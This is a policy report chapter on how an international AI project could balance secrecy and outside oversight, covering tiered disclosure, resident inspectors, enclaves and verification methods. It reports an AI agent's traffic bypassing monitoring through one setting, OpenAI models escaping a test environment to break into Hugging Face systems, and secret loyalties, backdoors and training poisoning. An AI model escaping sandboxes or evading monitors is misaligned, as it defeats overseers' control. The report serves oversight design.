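An international project would be an obvious target for the attackers in the last row. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, starts to set out what data centres would need to reach SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national American effort to reach it, which suggests that developers were still some way from doing so.

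Some of those attackers might also be members. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could champion MAGIC, and both have intelligence services that SL5 is meant to stop. To protect the weights from the project's own members, Forethought's plan would encrypt them, if the technology allows, and give each founder a part. Decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree, so with nine founders, six could unlock the weights and four could block it. This would protect the weights in storage, but the chips need usable weights to run the model, so a state that hosts a data centre would still have an opportunity to seize them.

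### Training methods

Training methods are the techniques that let a developer get more capability from the same computing power. According to a second RAND report, they are harder to contain than weights because they exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. RAND proposes five security levels for them too.

A leak would help rivals train strong models with less computing, which could undermine a ban based on how much computing a model uses. If a stolen method cut the computing needed by a factor of ten, a state could build a more capable model than the ban was meant to allow without exceeding the legal limit. Hausenloy and colleagues recognized this danger in their own plan. Research on making small models as capable as large ones might improve safety inside MAGIC, but anyone outside could apply it to the largest models. They wanted MAGIC to vet its research before sharing it,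 even with scientists from member states.

An overseer who knew nothing about the methods could not check whether the project had trained a model on the test questions it later passed, rewarded it for hiding mistakes, or used training data that taught it to favour one person. These checks require knowing what the project trained the model on and what it rewarded, but not most of the techniques that save computing. In practice, the same code may contain both kinds of information.

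### Evaluation results

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. A criminal could learn from detailed results on biological weapons which steps the model helps with, and could immediately use a list of prompts that defeated its safeguards. But an overseer needs the results to judge whether the project obeyed its own rules on when to stop.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran into this conflict in November 2026, after studying how much AI was speeding up research at the developer Anthropic. Anthropic let METR see internal evidence but kept the right to redact anything that was not public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said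 its aim was to avoid helping other developers. METR had reserved the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss, so readers at least know which parts they have to take on trust.

Anthropic's reason for secrecy would be weaker for an international project with a legal monopoly, because the project would have no lawful competitors. It could still cite competition from states outside the agreement.

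Over the following month, two developers chose to publish capability figures. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's scores for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen in training. OpenAI reports the logarithm, and a lower score is better:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log p(token)

Here N is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports a score of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, that score corresponds to an average uncertainty equal to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

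In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) accepted that the figures would help competitors but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers agree on capability limits, using perplexity as a shared measure. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) noted that they did not say where to set the first limit or who would check compliance. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argued that perplexity is a poor basis for a limit because it misses what models learn in later training and is easy to game.

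The exchange shows that developers can publish some capability figures they normally keep private, but outsiders cannot check these because OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code. Mowshowitz (2026) also pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. An overseer would need the test text as well as the score.

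### Compute logs

A compute log records which chips ran which job, when and for how long. A rival could use it to estimate the size and timing of the next model, and a saboteur could use it to work out which data centre was most important at the time.

An overseer without the log could miss an undeclared training run. Nvidia's H100, a chip that Hausenloy and colleagues mention, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed, 1,000 of them would reach the proposed limit in about 12 days:

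10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁶ seconds

Real runs are slower, but a large project could easily lose track of 1,000 chips for a few weeks. Totals would not show such a run if staff had recorded it as something else.

Totals for each use of computing are still worth having. Anthropic published its own breakdown in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk staff, which would let them examine the records behind the totals.

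### Instructions, values and users

Developers write down how they want a model to behave, including whose orders it should follow when orders conflict. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish documents of this kind, so the general rules need little secrecy. The detailed rules on topics such as weapons are more sensitive because reading them could show people how to get around them.

If the project kept the model's rules secret, an overseer could not tell whether the model had to obey the project's director without question. Forethought's plan would require a two-thirds majority to change the model's basic values, but member states can only vote sensibly on rules they have read. Published rules would only state how the model is meant to behave, so an overseer would also have to test whether it followed them.

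Records of who uses the model, and for what, would probably be the hardest for an overseer to obtain. They would contain companies' trade secrets, private people's questions and governments' military plans. Member states would regard their requests as secrets that still belonged to them, and could demand the same control that Europol's suppliers have over the information they provide. Yet an overseer would look in these records to see whether one government was using the model far more than the others, or whether an official was using it against domestic opponents.

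### Theft or takeover

People who want tight secrecy worry most that a model will be stolen. Forethought's draft treaty would count a model as secure only if nobody could steal it, even with a state-level cyberattack, and nobody could realistically make it unsafe. A theft could arm terrorists or a hostile state. It would also shorten the project's lead, leaving it less time to slow down or pause when a model looks dangerous. Hausenloy and colleagues believe such secrets can be kept, and cite the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak without the public learning its purpose. But Soviet spies inside the project passed on details of the bomb, which weakens the example.

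*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) warns that AI could help a small group seize power, most likely leaders of AI projects, heads of state or military officials. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. AI that surpassed human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could do their work and remove that check. Leaders could make the AI loyal only to themselves, someone could build in a secret loyalty that was hard to detect, or a few people could keep the most dangerous capabilities for their own use. The paper recommends that auditors look for secret loyalties and that several independent groups have access to the most capable systems.

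People who fear theft and people who fear a takeover agree about much of what the project should keep secret. Neither group wants copies of the weights to circulate, and good security also makes it harder for an insider to tamper with a model. Publishing the model's general rules, its broad test results and the total computing it used would help those who fear a takeover and give a thief little. Even the details of dangerous tests need only reach a few independent people, since the aim is for somebody outside the leadership to know them.

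The biggest disagreement is over who may run the newest models. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge a tension between inclusion and security, and would let many states join the ban while few took part in the most advanced research. Davidson and colleagues would see the few people with access as the danger. Dividing the work into compartments increases that danger, because each scientist sees one piece and only the leaders see the whole. Letting several states use the model under supervision, without giving them the model file, would reduce the risk of a takeover, but each new group of users would add some risk of misuse.

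The other serious conflict is over records of how the model is used. Suppose the defence ministry of a founding state asks the model to plan a cyber operation. Disclosure could warn the target, so the ministry has a strong case for keeping the request secret. But the plotters Forethought describes would work in ministries like this one, and the record might be the only sign that the operation's real target was the country's own parliament. That state's overseers could read its records, but if each state's overseers saw only their own state's records, nobody would see the whole pattern, as already happens with shared intelligence.

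A third apparent conflict, between secrecy and insiders' freedom to speak, can be avoided. Staff revealed much of what outsiders know about Europol's undeclared systems, but MAGIC's scientists could go to prison for similar disclosures. An exception for reports to a cleared overseer would pose little security risk, because the information would stay among people authorised to hold it.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends special internal audits in addition to government oversight, a risk-estimation team separate from the managers who handle those risks, and prepared responses to both theft of model weights and internal power grabs. Internal auditors would be a weak defence against a power grab if they reported to the person attempting it.

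Someone would have to decide what outside overseers may see. Forethought's examples of decisions that need a two-thirds majority include the model's values, releases of weights and deployment, but not overseers' access. If the founders left that to an ordinary vote, the United States could decide it alone with its 52% of the vote.

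## Giving each overseer a different level of access to AI secrets

Tiered disclosure gives different overseers different levels of access to the same secret. The founders of an international AI project could use it instead of opening a file to every overseer or to none. Europol used a simple version when it wrote a detailed threat assessment for police and a general one for legislators.

Proposals for AI companies use more levels of access. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes four, starting with full publication, followed by publication with the dangerous details removed. The aim is to separate the evidence for a safety claim from anything that would help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) would give the public high-level summaries and send sensitive detail to regulators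 and trusted third parties.

### Who could see what

The table applies the idea to three of the project's secrets. Cells marked "proposed" adapt published proposals for AI companies, and the rest are illustrations.

| Secret | Resident inspectors | Cleared reviewers | Cleared parliamentary panel | Member governments | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Use of the model, including its internals (proposed) | Use of the model through a controlled connection (proposed) | Nothing | Supervised use of the model | Nothing before release |
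| Evaluations | Full report (proposed) | Full report (proposed) | Redacted report, without dangerous instructions | Redacted report, also without training methods | Redacted report every quarter (proposed) |
| Compute logs | Full log | Full report | Monthly summary figures | Monthly summary figures | Yearly summary figure |

Nobody in the table receives a copy of the weights. The role of resident inspector is based on a proposal by Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that independent evaluators work inside developers' offices with the same access as the developer's own risk staff. This arrangement is common in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant.

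The panel of legislators cannot use the model, because a reviewer could tell them most of what they would learn from it. Member governments can use it, so that no single state has sole access to the newest capabilities. Only inspectors and reviewers see detailed figures on computing use, because an undeclared training run can be hidden in a total.

### How deep testers need to go

"Use of the model" can mean very different things. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths:

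- With black-box access, testers send the model questions and read its answers. They may also see its written reasoning or use a version that does not refuse dangerous requests.
- With grey-box access, they can also see the probabilities the model gives to possible next words and some of its internal activity, and can train it further on their own data.
- With white-box access, they can inspect and change all of its internal activity and set their own objective when they train it.

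Most outside testers had only black-box access when *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) was published. The paper argues that testers can try only a tiny share of possible questions, and that question-and-answer testing is unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. An overseer looking for a secret loyalty would face much the same problem, because such a loyalty would be very like a backdoor.

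Later experiments supported the argument. Che and colleagues (2025) studied models from which developers had tried to remove dangerous knowledge, and found that as few as 16 steps of further training could undo leading removal methods. Testers who could only ask the models questions might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. This matters most if someone steals the weights, because a thief can retrain the model. Black-box tests come closer to measuring the real risk if users can only chat with the model.

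Some flaws lie outside the model. In March 2026 METR placed one staff member at Anthropic for three weeks to attack the software that monitors the company's own AI agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring entirely. Questioning the model would not have revealed this flaw.

Deep access carries a security risk because testers who see a model's probabilities can work out details of its architecture, such as the size of its internal layers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think developers can manage this risk by keeping the model on their own servers or having the tests done on site. They would also give testers deeper access when the stakes are higher, with black-box access for a minor update and white-box access when a decision to release the model depends on the results. Casper co-wrote both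 Charnock papers, so they do not independently confirm the 2024 argument.

Deep access is also of little use if overseers don't have enough time to use it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

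### A dangerous result, tier by tier

Suppose the project finishes testing whether its newest model can help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Volunteers who used the model planned one difficult step far better than those who used only the internet, and the project's specialists judge the help serious.

The resident inspectors learn this the same day, because they can open the same results as the staff. They can read the transcripts, rerun the test and check what the model does after they train away its refusals. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose that evaluators report a serious finding to a senior safety official, then to an independent oversight body such as the board, and in exceptional cases to a government. An international project has no single government above it, so its founders would have to decide who receives the report in those exceptional cases. The founders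 could also let inspectors freeze the model for a few days while other overseers catch up.

The project tells member governments next, by Tuesday, but in little detail. California gives AI developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025), and the project could adopt the same deadline. It would report that the model had crossed a danger threshold, who had used it and whether it was frozen. Governments could then vote on whether to release the model without needing to know the name of the pathogen. A health agency preparing treatments would need the name, and the project could tell that agency alone.

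By Friday the cleared reviewers have the full report. A biologist among them can judge whether the model's help goes beyond what textbooks offer, and a statistician can check the trial's design. They also compare the report with Tuesday's alert. If the project understated the danger, they can tell the governments before the vote.

The following week, the parliamentary panel reads its version in a secure room. This version explains how the test worked, how large the effect was and what the project decided, but leaves out the pathogen, the steps and the prompts. The panel can question the director in closed session, and its members can ask their own parliaments to withhold contributions.

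The public learns from the next quarterly report that the model crossed the biological threshold, what the project did about it and whether the reviewers agreed. If outsiders were already using the model, three months would be too long to wait, and the project would have to announce immediately that it had withdrawn or restricted it.

### What reviewers see at AI companies

AI companies already use partial versions of these tiers. The most limited disclosure is a yes-or-no assurance. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note that OpenAI gave METR one by confirming that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI promises to publish results for major releases but says it may redact or summarise them to protect intellectual property or safety.

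In 2025, Anthropic produced a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. The company described the report as practice for obligations it might later take on under its own safety policy. METR received the unredacted report and an unredacted draft of Anthropic's internal review, sent Anthropic written questions and interviewed key employees (METR, 2025).

The two organisations repeated the exercise in early 2026 for a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed five passages from the public version, attributing four cuts to intellectual property and one to public safety. For each cut, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reason was right, whether the cut was fairly balanced against the public interest, and whether it affected any of METR's disagreements with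 the report. METR found that one of the four cuts attributed to intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive, and that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. It otherwise accepted the cuts.

Anthropic decided what to remove, and METR, an outside organisation that had read the removed text, checked those decisions. METR could not reverse a cut, but it could tell readers that the removed passages had little influence on its conclusions. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's sabotage was very low but not negligible. However, it criticised the evidence for several of the supporting claims.

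METR learned more from Anthropic's answers to its questions than from the five passages. Anthropic told it privately that an automated check for bad incentives in the model's training had failed to run on 4% of the training environments, and that one set of published sabotage tests had methodological problems. Neither fact was in the report, and a check on redactions covers only text that a developer wrote and then removed. METR published both facts but did not assess whether Anthropic should have included in the report what it had shared privately.

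The review also came after the release. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It reviewed Anthropic again in May 2026, this time on the risks of automating AI research. METR (2026) published an original and an updated version of that review, with an appendix on the differences, because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

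Reviewers at OpenAI had less freedom. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days there investigating how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reviewers could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the engagement. The reviewers could still explain how much the redactions mattered.

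Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since promised permanent access for an outside team and a narrower rule on redactions. Under that rule, Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or third-party confidential material, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" is still a wide category, and could cover the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November study.

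### What governments and regulators see

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets two tiers of access. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each covered model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The public gets at most summaries written by the developers. The AI Office can compare these summaries with the full documents, but it must keep trade secrets confidential. The national security exception gives a developer's home government a way to restrict what the Office sees.

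California's SB 53 also gives the public and the state different levels of access. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and send risk assessments and incident reports to the state's emergency office. ZwillGen, another law firm, says developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Martinez notes that the right to redact covers only those documents. The developer chooses the redactions, must describe and justify them as far as secrecy allows, and must keep the full text for five years. Nobody has to approve the redactions before publication, but an investigator could later compare the two texts.

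Incident reports go to the emergency office within 15 days if nobody is in imminent danger. According to Goodwin, the office or the attorney general may pass them to legislators, the governor or the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

Governments depend on goodwill to test AI models before release. On 25 September 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared new models with partners. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the British institute. By 11 October the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s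 testing of AI models* (2026). The US government had claimed a say over who could see secrets that belonged to the companies.

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that officials told the American testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order. The centre has kept its access and was expected to go on testing models internally. The order invites companies to give the government access to models up to 30 days before release; an earlier draft reportedly had 90 days.

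In November the centre was still not publishing its research and had no permanent leader. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. On 10 September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not released the voluntary framework for testing AI models that it finalised in August. The administration later refused to give key documents about the framework to the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

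### Who writes the summaries

Every tier of overseers below the inspectors relies on a summary written by someone else. If the project writes the summary, it can leave out an awkward test without redacting anything, as Anthropic's report left out the failed checks. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose that the evaluators write the public report. The developer would have a limited time to correct errors and request narrow redactions, and the evaluators would state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The paper also discusses an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings and disclose only that a review took place. Such a clause might persuade a company to volunteer for review, but an international project set up by treaty would not need that incentive.

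Resident inspectors can grow too close to the staff they work beside. The usual remedies are to rotate them, have colleagues outside the project review their findings, and bar them from taking a job on the project for some time afterwards. The parliamentary panel could also choose a few evaluations at random each year and have a reviewer compare the full reports with the summaries the panel received. Project staff would not know in advance which summaries would be checked.

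### Tiers that shrink quietly

The American centre stopped its reports on officials' instructions, and the public learned why from unnamed sources in the press. Congress began asking about this in August, roughly two months after the first news report. An international project could lose a tier of access in the same way if its director or largest member could change access by letter.

The project's founders could write the table of each overseer's access into the founding agreement and require a two-thirds vote to reduce any of that access. Forethought's plan requires the same majority for releasing model weights. The founders could also require the project to publish each change with its date and reason. Reviewers could use their quarterly reports to list the access requests the project had refused. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want developers to grant requests unless they have a specific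 reason not to, and to share that reason with the evaluator. Publishing the reports on fixed dates would also help, because people would notice if one were missing.

A powerful member could still informally pressure companies or staff, as the White House did over the British tests. But reviewers might notice the effect, because they would know what they had expected to receive.

### Rivals in the same tier

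A member government may pass what it reads to its own AI developers or intelligence service, or to a newspaper when that helps its case. The IAEA's restricted reports on Iran regularly reach the press. A hostile member would learn that the model was worth stealing just from Tuesday's alert about the biological test.

Marked copies, secure rooms and access logs can help trace a leak, but they are of little use when a diplomat paraphrases a report from memory. It would be safer to include in the government tier only information that the project could tolerate being published. The most dangerous details would then stay with a few inspectors and reviewers, whom the project could vet and whose devices it could control. There would also be little reason to withhold most of the government version from the public for long.

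The drawback is that governments would have little evidence when they voted on whether to release a model. Letting each group of rival states nominate some of the inspectors would partly solve this, because a government is more likely to believe a summary if someone it chose has read the full report. But a nominated inspector could also work for that state's intelligence service, as American officers did on the UN teams in Iraq. The project could require inspectors to work in pairs from rival states, use only its computers, and take no copies out of the building. Inspectors could still tell their governments what they had concluded, and the founders would have to decide whether the added trust justified that risk.

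## Checking AI records without seeing their content

Any inspector who reads a secret report can repeat what it says, but some checks do not need a human reader. Software can examine a secret record, release one agreed answer (such as whether a training run stayed within its limit), and delete everything else.

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, call this aim "structured transparency". An arrangement achieves it by enforcing preset rules on who may learn what, when, and how they may use it. One of their examples is a sniffer dog, which can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing its contents.

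People who receive information through ordinary disclosure can copy and reuse it. They also tend to receive more than they need. For example, a doorman who checks a customer's age on a driving licence also sees the address. If a trusted third party looks instead, that party learns even more and must then be overseen.

Trask and colleagues divide the task into five parts. If an overseer wanted to test an international project's model, these would mean:

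- **Input privacy:** the test runs on the model's weights without the overseer seeing them.
- **Output privacy:** the overseer cannot work out the weights from the result.
- **Input verification:** the overseer knows that the project supplied the right model.
- **Output verification:** both sides know that the agreed test produced the result.
- **Flow governance:** neither side can change the rules alone.

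No single tool provides all five.

### Fixing a record in advance

A cryptographic commitment makes later changes to a record detectable. It uses a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its fingerprint or to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

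Suppose the project computes the fingerprint of its compute log every midnight and sends it to the overseer, who learns nothing about the jobs in the log. Months later, the overseer asks to check the log for 3 March. The project loads the file onto a guarded computer, and the overseer's software computes the fingerprint again. The two fingerprints will match only if nobody has altered the file since that midnight. The project must also add a long random number to each file before hashing it. Otherwise the overseer could guess likely entries and hash each guess until one matched.

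If nobody kept a log, as at Europol, a commitment cannot replace it. A commitment also does not ensure that a log is accurate. If staff record a secret training run as maintenance, the fingerprint will match the false entry. The overseer therefore has to compare entries with other evidence, such as the data centre's power use.

### Checking a sample

An overseer could not check millions of records this way, but a random sample can reveal a lot. Suppose the overseer picks 300 records, and the check always exposes a false one. If 1% of all the records are false, the chance of catching at least one is:

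1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If only 0.1% of the records are false, the chance of detecting this falls to about 26%. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks would raise it to 96%. The total number of records hardly matters, so a small team can check a very large project.

The method will probably miss false records if there are only a few, even if they are important. If one record in a million is false, 300 checks will find it about 0.03% of the time. If the secret work ran on chips that are missing from the records, checking more records will never find it.

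### Testing a model whose weights stay hidden

To test a model, an overseer can use a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how two parties who distrust each other can use one:

1. The chip's maker builds unique secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise the chip's signature.
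2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops.
3. The chip computes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, then signs the results. This signed report is called an attestation.
4. Each party compares the report with the fingerprints it expects. If the source code is public, either party can rebuild the software and work out the right fingerprints itself.
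5. The project sends in its encrypted weights and the overseer sends in its encrypted questions.
6. Once both have approved the test code, the enclave runs it, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

The project cannot see the overseer's questions, so it cannot train the model on them. The paper cites evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models.

Each side may also want to hide parts of its code, which makes approval harder. The proposed solution is a list of permitted operations that only calculate and cannot send data out of the enclave. Software checks that the hidden code uses nothing else, so the other side can approve code it has not fully read.

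The result can still reveal secrets. A user who can ask a model unlimited questions can learn enough to imitate it, and Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Attestable Audits* that their enclave design does not prevent this. The two sides therefore have to agree on how many results may leave the enclave and how detailed they may be.

### Enclave trials from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested the method with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of biology test data in place of real secrets. With everyone on the same call, the exercise took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent the rest writing and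 approving the test.

Schnabl and colleagues, at Cambridge, tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a public model with 8 billion parameters (weights). They ran it in an enclave on ordinary processors. These processors cost 21.7 times as much per word as a graphics chip, and the enclave multiplied that cost by about 2.2. Compression lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%, so the audited model was not quite the same as the original. They expected enclaves on graphics chips to reduce the extra cost to about five times.

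Newer hardware has performed better. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran GLM-5.1, a model about 90 times larger, in an enclave on eight graphics chips. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the enclave slowed ordinary use by 6.7%. Recording the model's internal activity raised the slowdown to about 33%, because the inspection tools send far more messages between the main processor and the graphics chips, and the enclave has to encrypt them all. The figures come from Tinfoil, the company that sells the enclave service, but they suggest that testers can look inside a very large model with a tolerable slowdown.

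| Trial | Model | Hardware | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, UK institute and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2 | Nvidia H100 graphics chip | 28 minutes, mostly spent on agreement |
| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Ordinary processors | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on a graphics chip |
| Pour Demain and Tinfoil, 2026 | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion parameters | Eight Nvidia H200 graphics chips | 6.7% slower; about 33% with inspection tools |
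| Google and outside testers, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | One Nvidia H100 graphics chip | Under 5% slower, by Nvidia's estimate |

Google's trial was the first to protect real secrets on both sides. Isaac, Messing and Lum announced it in August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested a commercial Gemini model with unpublished questions from the benchmarking group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model with its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

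This protection was weaker in practice than in the design. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only public components would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google also supplied the model and the cloud, and its own services signed and checked the attestation that the enclave was genuine. AVERI therefore had to trust the company from which it was hiding its questions. An international project would need someone else to run at least the attestation.

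Schnabl and colleagues also show how to confirm that the tested model is the one in use. The enclave publishes the model's fingerprint with the test result. When someone later uses the model in another enclave, that enclave attests that each answer came from a model with the same fingerprint. Overseers could use this to check whether the project's staff were using the model that passed the tests, but only for work run in enclaves.

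### Re-running part of the training

Enclave tests examine a finished model, but an overseer may also need to know how the project trained it. Repeating a whole training run would take as much computation as the original. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeats only small parts of the run. It covers fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

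The system divides training into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers over a few training steps. During training, the developer saves the model's state at the edges of each block and commits to fingerprints of the saved data. Afterwards, the checker picks some blocks. For each one, an enclave loads the starting state, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the saved end state, without showing the checker the weights.

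Saving these records slowed training by 11% to 28% for a 14-billion-parameter model and by 18% to 36% for an 8-billion-parameter one, depending on the size of the blocks. For the larger model, the records also took up at least 179 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. That much storage would be a heavy burden for a project training a model from scratch on trillions of words, although the project could delete the records after each audit.

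The chance of catching a cheat depends on how much of the training the cheat changes. Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5% of the blocks would have a 99% chance of catching a developer who skipped half the training steps. If someone poisoned a tenth of the training examples, checking 20% of the blocks at random would have only a 36% chance of catching it, but checking 10% of the blocks where examples enter the model would raise that to 98%. If someone altered a tenth of the parameters at a single step, checking half the blocks would have only a 50% chance of catching it. An official who wanted to give the model a secret loyalty would choose poisoned examples or a small alteration, so an overseer would have to aim its checks at those methods.

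The overseer must also choose its sample after the developer has committed to the records. If checks begin during training, the developer can watch which blocks the enclave loads and shift its cheating to blocks that seem less likely to be checked.

Honest re-runs seldom match exactly because different chips round numbers differently. The checker must therefore allow a small error, which a cheat can exploit. Jin and colleagues found that a common low-precision number format left enough room to hide tampering with a model's answers, while a more precise format reduced the error by a factor of 1,000 or more.

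*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) found a similar problem in re-running tasks that combine several AI steps. Honest re-runs typically differed by 0.088 on the paper's scale, but a single limit for all tasks had to allow a difference of 0.608 to accommodate the least consistent one. Even with a limit fitted to each task, going from three re-runs to five hardly changed how many false results were caught. An overseer who sets a loose limit cannot make up for it by running more checks.

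### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. The friend hides the balls behind their back, swaps them or not, and shows them to you again, and you say whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, you would guess right half the time, so the chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million (1 in 2²⁰). After 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced that the colours differ but hasn't learned which ball is which colour.

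For an AI model, the project would commit to the weights and every step of a calculation, then answer random mathematical challenges that a false calculation would almost certainly fail. The overseer could then check the whole calculation, rather than a sample, without having to trust a chip maker.

The drawback is that these proofs are slow to produce. Jin and colleagues cite systems that take thousands of times as long as the calculation itself, and up to 15 minutes to prove one token from a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a 500-token answer would take more than five days. Proofs of simple sums are much faster. The project could, for instance, prove that the monthly computing total it gave to member governments matched the detailed log it had committed to, without showing them the log.

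### Designs for checking between states

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) combines several of these ideas into a plan for checking large training runs. AI chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights in their memory, developers would keep enough information to show inspectors how they had produced those weights, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could collect a large number in secret. Tracking sales is meant to find chips missing from the records, which sampling cannot do.

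Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expanded this into a scheme for projects that use thousands of chips for months. States would have to check that the work a developer declares is what it claims to be and follows the rules. They would also have to check that known data centres do no undeclared work and that nobody has hidden data centres. The paper proposes six layers of checks:

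| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features inside AI chips | Chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis | States may not trust the suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether declared work explains all the activity | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
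| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between staff accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Governments gather their own evidence | Other states find it hard to verify |

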